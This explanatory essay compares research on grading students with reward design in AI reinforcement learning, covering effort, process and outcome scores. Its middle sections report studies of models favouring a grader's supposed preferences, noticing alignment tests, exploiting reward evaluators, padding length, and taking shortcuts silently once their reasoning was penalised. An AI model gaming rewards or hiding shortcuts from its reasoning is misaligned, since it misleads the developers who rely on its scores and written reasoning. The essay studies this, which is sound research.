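# Effort, improvement or results: what research on grading students teaches about rewarding AI systems

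## What grades and AI rewards each do

*A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) defines grading as attaching a symbol or number to a student's work, whether one exam paper or a whole term's work. Reinforcement learning is a method of training AI systems in which the system makes attempts at a task, each attempt gets a number called a reward, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Both involve a learner (the student or AI model) whose work is scored and an evaluator (the teacher, human rater, program or AI judge) that scores it. In both, somebody has to decide what the score measures and what to compare it with. Researchers have seldom studied the two together, so most parallels between them are inferences from separate literatures.

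Suppose two pupils each solve six of the ten equations on a test, but their teacher had expected nine from the first and three from the second. An outside examiner who knew nothing of the expectations would give both six out of ten. The teacher might feel that the first pupil coasted and the second did remarkably well, and give the second a higher mark. This would be ability-relative grading, which means marking the same work higher or lower according to the learner's known or supposed ability. Brookhart and colleagues cite a 1935 survey of 443 schools in which 2 percent had made something like it official, giving a general rating on some such basis as the "degree to which the pupil is working to capacity".

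Whether the two pupils should get the same mark depends on what the mark is for.

### The jobs of a grade

Surveys of educators turn up six purposes of grading, which Guskey (2020), in *Rethinking Your Grading System*, lists: telling families how a student stands, giving students information for self-evaluation, sorting students for instruction, providing incentives, evaluating teaching programmes, and documenting effort or responsibility. Most of these come down to three jobs. A grade can report attainment, it can motivate, and it can help the student improve. (Sorting students and evaluating programmes are uses of the report. Documenting effort is also a report, but of something other than attainment.)

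A grade that reports attainment should be the same for both pupils, because a parent or a university wants to know how many equations each pupil can solve. A teacher who mainly wants to motivate has some reason to praise the second pupil and warn the first. If the aim is improvement, a note on which four equations went wrong and why matters far more than the grade.

Using one grade for all these purposes causes trouble when its readers disagree about which purpose it serves. *What Are Grades Really For?* (Blad, 2025) describes a survey of a Midwestern school district in which families were far more likely than teachers and administrators to believe that grades reflect mastery. It also reports an analysis of students in two districts who were chronically absent and tested below grade level. In 2021–22, 40 percent of them still had a B average or better in core subjects. Teachers may have given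 those Bs as encouragement or out of leniency, but a parent who read one as a measure of attainment was misled.

Whether grades work can also depend on which outcome is measured, even for the same students. *A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from elementary and secondary schools and found that grades raised achievement but lowered motivation, compared with no feedback on performance.

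The case for grades is weakest for the third job. *Exploring perceptions of alternative assessment and grading in graduate anatomy education* calls a bare grade "feedout" rather than feedback because it places the student against some criteria without showing the gaps in their knowledge. In a 1958 experiment by Ellis Page, students who received standard comments with their grade later scored higher than students who received only a score and a grade, and students with individualised comments did better still. An article in the education magazine Phi Delta Kappan cites this experiment and concludes that a grade alone does nothing to improve learning. The experiment does not support that conclusion, because it shows only that comments add something to a grade. Koenka and colleagues made the comparison it lacks, between a bare grade and no grade.

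### How a reward changes a model

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ and draws one, so the same question can get different answers. These probabilities are the model's current policy. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy the same way, as a probability for each action in each situation. The usual symbol is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine what it produces.

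Training repeats a short loop. The model draws responses to a batch of prompts. An evaluator gives each response a reward $R(x,y)$. The evaluator may be a program that compares the response with a known answer, or it may be a reward model, a second network that developers have trained to predict which responses people prefer. Then a separate piece of software, the optimiser, changes the parameters. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds its account of the subject on one form of equation, the policy-gradient update, which for a whole response reads:

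$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\bigl(R(x,y) - b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the response $y$ more likely. The learning rate $\alpha$ is a small positive number that scales the step. The bracket in the middle is the advantage, which is the actual score minus the baseline $b(x)$, the score the model would be expected to get on this prompt. The advantage measures how much better or worse than expected the response was. The update makes the response more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the step is bigger when the score is further from the baseline.

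The model learns from a limited sample of its own random attempts, so updates based on raw rewards vary erratically. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives the standard reason for subtracting a baseline from the reward: it reduces this variation without changing the average update, as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular response.

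A model with a single parameter $\theta$ and only two possible answers, right and wrong, is enough to show the arithmetic. Its probability of giving the right answer is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so the direction term is $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected score, which is also the baseline, is $p$. The learning rate here is 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, so that the changes are visible.

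| Chance of right answer before | Answer drawn | Reward | Baseline | Advantage | Change in $\theta$ | Chance of right answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | right | 1 | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.5625 | 36.9% |
| 25% | wrong | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.0625 | 26.2% |
| 90% | right | 1 | 0.90 | +0.10 | +0.0100 | 90.1% |
| 90% | wrong | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | +0.8100 | 95.3% |

In the first row the model usually fails, happens to succeed, and shifts strongly towards the answer that worked. In the second it fails as expected, and little changes. (The change in $\theta$ is positive even here, because making the wrong answer less likely makes the right one more likely.)

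The weak and strong models in the first and third rows correspond to the two pupils. Both give the same correct answer, and the evaluator gives each a score of exactly 1. The update then changes the weak model a great deal and the strong one very little, partly because a probability near its ceiling has little room to rise, and partly because the advantage is 0.75 for the weak model and 0.10 for the strong one. This kind of training can therefore give equal work an equal score and still take expectations into account in the update, whereas a teacher who gives only one mark has no second step in which to do so.

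### Who or what responds to the score

A grade differs from a training reward mainly in that a student decides how to respond to it. She may study harder, drop the subject, dispute the mark or forget about it, and two students with the same grade may do opposite things. Their responses depend largely on what they take the grade to mean. *Graduate grade inflation at a U.S. research-intensive university* cites work by Gray and Bunte that links low grades to better performance later in a course, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that low marks simply discourage students.

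A training reward can change a model without the model reading it. The optimiser uses the reward to scale the update to the model's parameters, and the number need never appear in the model's input. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential 2022 essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues from this mechanism that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a training program rewards a robot for picking up rubbish, the updates strengthen whatever computations led the robot to recognise rubbish, approach it and put it away, but it does not follow that the robot now wants reward.

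A training reward therefore does mainly the third of a grade's three jobs, and does it in a way teachers cannot. It contains no more explanation than a bare grade, since a 0 gives no hint of the right answer. But the learner does not have to work out what to change, because the mathematics determines the direction of the change. There is also nobody to encourage or dishearten in the ordinary sense, so findings about students who lose heart over their marks need a separate argument before they can be applied to AI training.

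However, a model can learn to anticipate what its evaluator rewards, as human students do. The anatomy-education paper describes "strategic" learners who concentrate on the content that will earn them higher grades. A model can learn to do something similar without ever seeing a grade. If reasoning about the evaluator tends to produce high-scoring answers, the training updates will strengthen that reasoning along with everything else that led to those answers.

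*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model late in training that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt referred to a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model chose an even number in its written reasoning and answered 4.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, built a more systematic test because one odd transcript is weak evidence. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain programming style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite style. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its grader is said to like, the model's beliefs about the grader are influencing its code. When the test was run on successive versions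 of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run, the tendency to favour the grader's preference generally grew. These versions came from before any safety training, so the result concerns what capability training can produce, not how the finished product behaves.

A second study of o3 supports this. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the model's written reasoning over a similar stretch of training. The share of alignment tests in which the reasoning mentioned that the task looked like an alignment test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent, although the training had included no tasks of that kind.

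These findings do not settle the 2022 essay's first claim, that systems trained in this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. A model might follow the grader's supposed preferences only as a means to something else, and the definition of reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues use covers both cases. But Alex Turner, who wrote the essay under the name TurnTrout, now thinks it likelier than he did in 2022 that a model could come to pursue reward itself, and he has withdrawn one supporting argument. He had reasoned that a system early in training could not seek reward because it would not yet know what reward was. Language models, however, learn the concept from ordinary text before reinforcement learning begins, so the updates can strengthen it. The safest summary is that a training reward changes a model without the model having to read it, and that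 it can produce a model that behaves as if it were working out what the evaluator wants.

### What a score can measure

So far the score has been for a right answer, but it can be for other things. *What We Learn from Grades*, from ASCD, an American association for educators, mentions that many schools give separate marks for product, process and progress. The AI literature divides scores differently and uses some of the same words in other senses. ASCD uses "process" to mean effort and timeliness, while a process reward in AI training scores whether each step of the reasoning is sound. To avoid confusion, the table separates four kinds of score and applies them to the second pupil's test, with some invented details, and to a model that solves mathematics problems.

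| Score | What it measures | The pupil | The AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | The result alone | 6 of 10 final answers correct | 1 for a correct final answer, 0 otherwise |
| Process score | How well the learner carried out the steps | Sound method in 8 of 10, with two slips in the last line | Share of reasoning steps that are correct |
| Effort score | How much work the learner put in, or appears to have put in, whatever its quality | All 10 questions attempted, two hours spent | Length of the written reasoning |
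| Growth score | The difference between present and earlier performance | 3 more correct than on the last test | Rise in the share of correct answers since an earlier version |

Evaluators rarely observe effort itself. They see signs of it, such as hours logged or pages filled, which a learner can produce without much thought.

Outcome and process rewards can also be hard to tell apart in AI practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an outcome reward model as often giving a score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it looks like it scores the process. But its training labels record only whether the final answer was correct, and every token in a response gets the same label. A process reward model is trained on a separate label for each step, typically correct, neutral or incorrect. Whether a score is a process score depends on what it measures, not on how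 often it is given. Even a correct step may not help solve the problem.

### What a result is judged against

A score of six out of ten is good or bad only in comparison with something else. *The effects of teachers' reference norm orientations on students' implicit theories* (Dickhäuser, Janke and colleagues, 2017) describes three standards of comparison that the German psychologist Falko Rheinberg distinguished. A criterial standard compares the result with a fixed requirement. A social standard compares it with other students' results. An individual standard, which Dickhäuser and colleagues call temporal, compares it with the same student's earlier results.

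Suppose two pupils both score six on a test where the pass mark is five and the class average is seven. On the previous test, the first scored nine and the second scored three. Both did well enough by the criterial standard, because they passed, but poorly by the social standard, because they scored below the average. Only the individual standard, which compares each pupil with his own earlier score, separates them, because the first did much worse than before and the second doubled his score.

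Teachers cannot always choose which standard to use. As Dickhäuser and colleagues point out, a test of mastery calls for a criterial standard, while a scholarship with a fixed number of places forces a social one. Teachers have more freedom when they write a comment under a test or speak to a student after class, and they differ in which standard they prefer there. Rheinberg devised a test to measure this preference, and Lorenz (1982) describes it in *On Some Psychological Aspects of Mathematics Achievement Assessment and Classroom Interaction*. Teachers evaluate the scores of nine fictitious students, and they also see each student's two previous scores and the class average on all three occasions. Suppose a student has improved but is still below average. A teacher who is pleased with the student is using the individual standard, and one who is disappointed is using the social standard.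 A teacher can also hold both standards and think that good work means both improving and doing better than others.

The individual standard is easy to confuse with ability-relative grading because both favour the second pupil here. The individual standard needs a record of past results, whereas ability-relative grading may rest only on the teacher's impression of what a pupil is capable of.

### When a mark matches the expectation

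A teacher's impressions of pupils can match their later results for three different reasons, which the psychologist Lee Jussim distinguishes. Suppose the first pupil gets nine in the end-of-year test and the second gets three, as the teacher predicted. The teacher may simply have known the pupils well. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007) calls an expectation accurate when it matches what the student achieves and did not cause the achievement.

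The other two explanations begin with a mistaken belief. In expectation bias, the belief changes the score while the work stays the same. The teacher gives the first pupil the benefit of the doubt on a half-finished solution and refuses it to the second for an identical one. Neither pupil has learned any more or less as a result; the confirmation exists only in the teacher's judgement. In a self-fulfilling expectation, the belief changes the learner. The teacher offers the first pupil harder problems and more support, the pupil learns more, and by the end of the year a belief that was false in September has become true. (Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson's Pygmalion experiment of 1968 made this idea famous.)

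A second marker who does not know the pupils can help to expose bias, because their marks should not be inflated or deflated in the same way. But they will not detect a self-fulfilling expectation, because by then the pupil whom the teacher expected to do well really has written a better paper. To find that effect, a researcher has to vary what teachers believe about their pupils before the teaching happens and check whether the pupils' learning changes as a result.

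The distinction should also apply to AI evaluators, though this is an inference from the definitions. An AI judge that scores an answer lower after reading that a weaker model wrote it shows expectation bias. If developers give a model less training because they think it has little potential, and it then performs poorly, the expectation is self-fulfilling. A baseline is also an expectation, but it differs from both cases because it is an explicit part of the update and doesn't change the score.

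In a classroom, both effects can change the same pupil's grade. He may learn less because the teacher expected little of him, and then lose another mark on what he did learn.

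## Choosing whether to score effort, method or result

### Grading for effort at Benedict College

Benedict College, a historically Black college in South Carolina, admits nearly anyone with a high school diploma. In the years before 2002, it lost 33 to 51 percent of its first-year students each year. Its president, the economist David Swinton, thought many of them had never learned to link work with success. In 2002 he introduced a grading policy called Success Equals Effort to teach students "the connection between effort and result in the classroom", as he put it in The EDU Ledger's *Deconstructing Controversy With Innovation, Information*.

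Professors now had to give first- and second-year students one grade for knowledge and another for effort. The American Association of University Professors' report *Academic Freedom and Tenure* (2005) says effort counted for 60 percent in first-year courses and 50 percent in second-year ones. Knowledge meant test scores and written assignments. Effort meant attending class, handing in homework and taking part in study and tutoring sessions, all of which a student could do while learning very little. Professors could add to this definition, but David Swinton told the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald (*Grading system spurs controversy at South Carolina college*) that attendance and completed assignments were the minimum.

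Milwood Motley, who taught biology, followed the policy for one semester. He had to give a C to a student who regularly attended class and labs but never scored as high as 40 percent on a test. He then went back to grading on knowledge. Larry Williams, who taught environmental health, had refused to follow the policy from the start. When both declined to change their grades in 2004, the college dismissed them for insubordination. "A student has to learn," Motley wrote to his dean. "He can't simply try to learn." David Swinton answered such criticism by saying that effort did not have to count in third- and fourth-year courses, so nobody could graduate on effort alone. The AAUP sided with the professors, but mainly because it holds that grading is the faculty's business, which has no bearing on whether effort grades work.

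The evidence on that comes from the college's records, which another economist named Swinton analysed. Omari Swinton's *The effect of effort grading on learning* (2010) found a strong positive correlation between students' effort grades and their knowledge grades. He argues that "under some restrictions" this can be read as effort producing knowledge.

Each of his two statistical methods works only under certain restrictions. Fixed-effect estimates remove influences that stay constant, such as a student's general ability when that student's own courses are compared, but not influences that vary, such as a liking for biology that leads a student to both attend more and learn more. Two-stage least squares needs an outside factor that affects the knowledge grade only by changing how hard students work. The same professor also gave both the effort and knowledge grades, so a good impression of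 a diligent student could have raised the knowledge grade too. Even if effort does produce knowledge, grading effort may not have made anyone work harder.

The college also wanted to keep more of its students. *Noncognitive Ability, College Learning, and Student Retention* (Swinton, 2007) compares the 629 students who entered in autumn 2004, when strict enforcement began, with the five classes before them. Grades were higher under the policy, but more students left. By the fourth semester, 52 percent of the new class had left, compared with 45 to 49 percent of the classes that entered from 2000 to 2003. After adjusting for admission test scores, high school grades, age and sex, Swinton estimated that the risk of dropping out in a given semester was about 21 percent higher under the policy. There was no such rise among students further on in their degrees, whom the policy did not cover. These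 figures come from a preliminary version of a paper that the Journal of Negro Education published in 2017.

His explanation is that the policy demanded more work than some students were willing to do, even when it earned them better grades. The extra dropouts came disproportionately from students with above-average high school records, who may have had little need of marks for attendance. They may also have used their improved grades to transfer, but the data cannot show this. One class is limited evidence, though, and the class of 1999 had lost 53 percent of its students without any such policy. Later, in *An A for Effort* (2015), Swinton found no significant change in graduation rates, although those who graduated did so sooner. The evidence that effort grading either drove students away or kept them is therefore weak.

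### Paying students for work or for results

Randomised trials allow a cleaner comparison than studying one college before and after a policy took effect. In several trials, economists paid some students for "inputs", such as reading or practice, and others for "outputs", such as test scores. Payments differ from grades, but both require choosing what to reward.

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports trials in 203 schools with about 27,000 students, roughly half of them in control schools that offered no payments. In Dallas, second graders earned $2 for each book they read if they scored at least 80 percent on a short quiz about it. In New York, fourth graders could earn up to $250 and seventh graders up to $500 for their scores on ten tests during the year. In Chicago, ninth graders earned $50 for each A, $35 for each B and $20 for each C in five core courses.

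Hirshleifer (2021), in *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, compared the two kinds of reward in one trial of 45 classrooms of fourth to sixth graders in Mumbai and Pune, all using the same mathematics software. In each unit, the children worked through practice modules and then took a test. Some classes earned points for mastering the modules, others earned points for correct answers on the test, and a control group earned nothing. Children could spend the points on small prizes, worth up to about 200 rupees per unit under either scheme. A few days after the first test, all the children took a second, unrewarded test, which Hirshleifer used to measure learning.

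The table gives the effects on tests that carried no payment, in standard deviations (σ), a measure of how widely students' scores spread. An effect of 0.58σ would move a student from the middle of the control group to about the 72nd percentile.

| Trial | What students were paid for | Effect on unpaid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, grade 2 (Fryer) | Books read, with a quiz passed | Reading +0.01σ, mathematics +0.08σ |
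| New York, grade 4 (Fryer) | Test scores | Reading −0.03σ, mathematics +0.06σ |
| New York, grade 7 (Fryer) | Test scores | Reading 0.00σ, mathematics −0.03σ |
| Chicago, grade 9 (Fryer) | Course grades | Reading −0.01σ, mathematics −0.01σ |
| India, grades 4–6 (Hirshleifer) | Practice modules mastered | Mathematics +0.58σ |
| India, grades 4–6 (Hirshleifer) | Correct answers on a unit test | Mathematics +0.24σ |

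None of the American effects differs reliably from zero. The trials were likely to detect only effects of about 0.15 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed smaller benefits. In New York, the payments did not raise scores even on the tests students were paid for, and seventh graders did slightly worse on the final paid mathematics test.

The one exception was Dallas children who took their reading test in English, who gained 0.17σ. Scores for those in bilingual classes, who took a Spanish test, fell by 0.12σ, which could be due to chance. In a draft with the same title, Fryer (2010) had concluded that rewards for inputs raise achievement and rewards for outputs do not. But the published article treats the idea that inputs work better as speculation, because the evidence comes from one subgroup in one city and from comparisons between cities that also differed in age group and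 payment scheme.

The Indian trial is much stronger evidence. Paying for modules raised scores by about 0.34σ more than paying for test answers, a statistically significant difference, whereas the 0.24σ gain from paying for test answers was not significant in the main analysis. Paying for modules was also cheaper, at $0.32 per student for each 0.1σ gained, against $0.60. The children paid for modules did better even on the first test, which the other group was paid for. They beat the control group by 0.52σ, compared with 0.37σ for the children paid for test answers.

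Two features of the trial help explain why its effects are so much larger than the American ones. First, the test drew its questions from the same pools as the practice modules, so it measured exactly what the children had practised, while Fryer used broad standardised tests. Second, about a quarter of the students never took the final test, mostly because teachers left out children who were working below grade level, so the result applies to children who were ready for the material.

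*Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, with about four thousand students in total, that used goals instead of payments. In one, students set a goal for their performance in the course. In the other, they set a goal for how many online practice exams to complete. The practice goals clearly increased the number of practice exams completed and had a marginally significant effect on course performance. The performance goals had only small effects. These results support the same conclusion as the Indian trial, but more weakly, because neither experiment compared the two kinds of goal.

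### Why paying for the work can beat paying for the result

Paying a child more for a high test score will not help her if she has no idea how to get one. Fryer found signs of this problem in New York, where researchers followed twelve students and their families and observed ten classrooms. After each test, they asked students what they could do to earn more next time. Students struggled to answer. They suggested reading the questions more carefully or checking that they had entered their answers correctly, but none mentioned studying harder, doing homework or asking a teacher for help. The Dallas children did not have this problem, because they only needed to know how to read a book.

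Fryer offers three other possible explanations. Students may know what to do but lack the self-control to do it for a reward weeks away. Good results may depend on things students can't control, such as good teaching. Or test scores may be so unpredictable that working for them seems pointless.

The Indian data give some support to the self-control explanation. Before the trial, Hirshleifer had the children choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, and classed about 16 percent of them as unusually impatient. These children gained an extra 0.28σ from being rewarded for modules, which gave them points as they worked. But patient children gained a lot too, so impatience cannot be the full explanation. Ignorance, at least in its simplest form, probably doesn't fully explain the results either. Staff had told every class how the modules worked and why the worked examples were useful,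 yet the children rewarded for test answers did no more on the modules than the control group.

Hirshleifer paid children for mastering modules, which meant getting eight of the last ten questions right at the first attempt. The software showed a worked solution after each mistake. Hirshleifer did not pay for time because a child could leave the software open and do something else, and observers did see children playing the games on their tablets. The reward seems to have increased children's attention more than the time they spent. Children who were paid for modules needed markedly fewer questions to master them, but did not spend significantly more time on them.

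The trials support rewarding students for successfully completing useful work, soon after they do it. They provide almost no evidence in favour of rewarding the time or trouble it took, so "inputs beat outputs" is misleading if it suggests that schools should reward effort. Mastering a module is itself a small result with a built-in check on quality, and Hirshleifer acknowledges that "intermediate output" would be a fair name for it. The Dallas quiz was a similar but weaker check. Benedict rewarded attendance and completed homework with no comparable check.

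### What effort could mean for an AI model

A model does not get tired or bored, so effort has to mean a measurable amount of work: the computation it uses, the number of steps it takes, or the length of its written reasoning. These usually rise together in a language model, because it performs a round of computation for every token it writes. Length is a better measure of a model's effort than attendance is of a student's, in that a child can sit in front of a mathematics program and play games, but a model that writes 2,000 tokens has done 2,000 tokens' worth of computation, even if it spent most of that computation repeating itself.

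More reasoning often helps with hard problems, so developers may be tempted to reward length. In an invented example, a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds 0.1 points for every 100 tokens. The model gives a correct 200-token answer half the time and a wrong 1,500-token answer the other half.

| Answer | Points for correctness | Points for length | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
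| Correct, 200 tokens | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.15 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.15 |

The average score is 1.35, so the training update makes the correct answer less likely and the wrong one more likely. If the model happens to pad the correct answer to 1,500 tokens, that answer earns 2.5 points, and training will push the model towards padding everything. A student has to spend an evening padding an essay, but the model loses nothing by padding unless the developer subtracts points for it.

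Few developers would add such a bonus on purpose, but the evaluator can introduce it. Longer answers often contain more useful detail, so people and AI judges tend to prefer them, and a reward model trained on those preferences can learn to reward length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained models on a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary training on human preferences. They measured improvement using simulated human preferences, so the result casts doubt on the judges as well as the training.

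Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the bias toward longer answers in a widely used test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. When they told the same model to be either concise or verbose, its win rate was 22.9 percent when concise and 64.3 percent when verbose. They then fitted a statistical model of the judge's choices that accounted for the difference in length between the two answers, and used it to estimate the win rates had the lengths been equal. The adjusted win rates ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent, and the adjusted scores agreed better with people's rankings on a public comparison site. The correction evidently removed more error than it added, though a correction like this can go too far when the extra length contains something useful.

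Length can also affect training through the arithmetic of the update, even when the evaluator looks only at the final answer. GRPO, a common training method, draws several answers to the same question and compares each one's score with the group's average. In the version set out by Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, the program divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens:

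$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} (\text{advantage of answer } i)\times(\text{change in the probability of token } t)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and the expression leaves out some terms that limit the size of each update. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.5, each token gets a weight of −0.005 in a 100-token answer and −0.0005 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this as one reason why wrong answers grow longer during training. When they removed the division by length, their models used fewer tokens without losing accuracy.

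Developers can also set length directly. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt and used a reward of this form:

$$R = \begin{cases}1 - \alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n| & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ -\alpha\,|n_{\text{target}} - n| & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the actual length and $\alpha$ sets the price of missing the target. If $\alpha$ is 0.0003, a correct answer that runs 1,000 tokens over still earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0. The resulting models were more accurate when they had more room, so the extra computation was useful. But the reward treats it as a budget that the user sets, and a model gains nothing by using more than it was given.

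### Scoring the method

A process score measures whether the steps are sound, regardless of how many there are. A correct three-line proof therefore scores higher than a ten-page proof with a fatal error on its first page, even though the longer proof shows more effort.

Early comparisons of feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers had mixed results. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that both kinds produced about the same share of correct final answers on primary-school problems. Correct reasoning, however, required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Their best systems cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4 percent, from a previous best of 14.0 percent.

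In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78 percent of the problems, compared with 72 percent for one trained on final answers. The reward models only chose among finished solutions. The researchers did not train the model that wrote the solutions to score well with the step-by-step reward model, so it had no chance to find that reward model's mistakes.

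Developers who tried to reward each step of a model's reasoning ran into trouble. *DeepSeek-R1*, the 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that did much to popularise training on final answers, lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. It was hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the evaluator. A program that compares a final answer with a known solution avoids most of these problems, and in late 2025 Wang and colleagues described rewarding only correct final answers as the dominant approach.

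They also describe its weaknesses. It rewards a right answer reached by faulty reasoning and gives nothing for sound reasoning with a slip at the end. The model also learns little when questions are much too hard or too easy, because nearly every attempt then gets the same score. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem and makes eight attempts, all eight will fail about 92 percent of the time. Each attempt's score of 0 then equals the group's average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

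In AI training, the optimiser already works out which way to change the model, but an outcome score gives it no information about which step mattered. This is the nearest equivalent to the New York students not knowing how to raise their scores, although the comparison is an inference and the mechanism is different. If a 40-step solution fails at step 31, the update discourages the 30 good steps along with the bad one. Over many attempts, training should still favour the good steps, because they appear more often in successful solutions. A process score can reduce the number of attempts needed, just as paying for mastered modules gave children something they could act on. Fryer's explanation about self-control has no obvious equivalent, because the optimiser applies the update whether the reward comes early or late.

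Wang and colleagues propose a process score that rates the reasoning as a whole, so nobody has to divide it into steps. It covers three qualities: confidence, meaning the probability the model gave to its own words; relevance to the question, any supporting documents and the answer; and coherence. They average confidence over the tokens of the reasoning instead of adding it up, so as not to penalise a model for exploring at length. In one experiment, a model wrote 20 responses to each question. The researchers trained one copy to prefer the response with the best reasoning score to the one with the worst, without checking which answers were correct, and another to prefer a randomly chosen correct response to a randomly chosen wrong one. The copy trained on reasoning scores did better. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, they report gains of 8.8 points on a mathematics test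 and 7.1 on a test of predicting what code does.

This result may not mean that process scores are better in general. The reasoning-score method picked the most extreme pair of responses, while the answer-based method picked at random, so the first had sharper contrasts to learn from. Most of the useful information also seems to have come from the coherence rating. When the researchers used the scores only to choose among Llama's finished responses, coherence alone chose a correct answer 78.6 percent of the time, and all three qualities together did no better. Confidence alone did worse than choosing at random. The coherence rating came from a separate reward model with 70 billion parameters, nearly nine times the size of the models in training, so some of the gain may reflect the larger model's ability to recognize good answers rather than its assessment of the reasoning. The experiment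 does show that, at least for small models, a score for reasoning can teach something that a right-or-wrong label misses.

### When the learner writes for the evaluator

A process score also depends on the learner showing how it really reached the answer. A pupil who copied an answer from a neighbour can write out a textbook method above it, and a teacher who marks the method will reward the copying. In AI training the same problem can arise without intent to deceive, because the optimiser reinforces whatever writing scores well.

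Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent, so anyone reading only the reasoning might have overestimated any fall in shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

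Such a penalty can backfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut always earns the 1 point for a correct answer, an honest attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, and a model that mentions using a shortcut loses half a point. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average, an open shortcut 0.5 and a silent shortcut 1. Once the model produces a few silent shortcuts, training will favour them. A large enough penalty would make open shortcuts earn less than honest attempts, but silent shortcuts would still earn 1 point. To reduce that reward, the developer has to detect the shortcut in what the model did, for example by inspecting the code it submitted.

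The Google case does not directly test process scores in mathematics, where an evaluator rewards correct steps and has no reason to penalise candour. But any score on the reasoning gives the model some incentive to change what it writes there. For example, a reward for coherence could teach a model to leave out its false starts. That may be harmless if the user only wants a clear solution, but developers who rely on the reasoning to find out what the model is doing would lose useful information.

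### Which score to choose

An outcome score is the best choice when an easy, reliable check covers most of what matters and the learner already succeeds some of the time. Examples include mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with thorough tests. If the tests are poor, incorrect programs can also score well. In schools, an outcome score is also the right basis for a grade that tells others what a student can do, which is why Motley's C was misleading. It works less well for motivating students, unless they know how to improve their results and the reward comes soon enough to matter to them.

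Scoring the process is worthwhile when right answers often come from bad reasoning, or when success is so rare that the learner gains almost nothing from results alone. The evaluator must be able to tell a sound step from one that is merely plausible, even as the learner adapts to the evaluator. Where no one can judge the steps that well, it is often safer to break the task into smaller parts with checkable results, which is close to what the Indian software did with its modules. Developers who need a model's reasoning as evidence of its behaviour have good reason not to score that reasoning at all, and to judge the method from the work the model submits.

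Rewarding effort is harder to justify than rewarding method or result. There is a case for rewarding students' effort when the work is known to help, a teacher can check that they did it, and they would not otherwise see its value. Even then, a separate mark for effort would mislead fewer people than Benedict's combined grade, in which an A for effort and an F for knowledge made a C. The case is weaker for an AI model, because it needs no encouragement to keep going and can produce the signs of effort without limit. When extra computation improves the answer, a score for the answer already rewards it.

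## Combining several marks or keeping them apart

Under Benedict College's first-year weights, 60 percent for effort and 40 percent for knowledge, a student who earns 95 for effort and 50 for knowledge gets 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 50 = 77. A student who earns 65 for effort and 95 for knowledge also gets 77. These students need different help, because the first is working hard and struggling while the second has mastered the course without much visible work. A student with a 77 could have any knowledge mark from 42.5 (with full marks for effort) to 100 (with about 62 for effort).

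Under these weights, each extra point for effort makes up for 1.5 points of missing knowledge, so a student who finds attendance easier than chemistry can raise their grade without learning more chemistry.

### What teachers put into a grade

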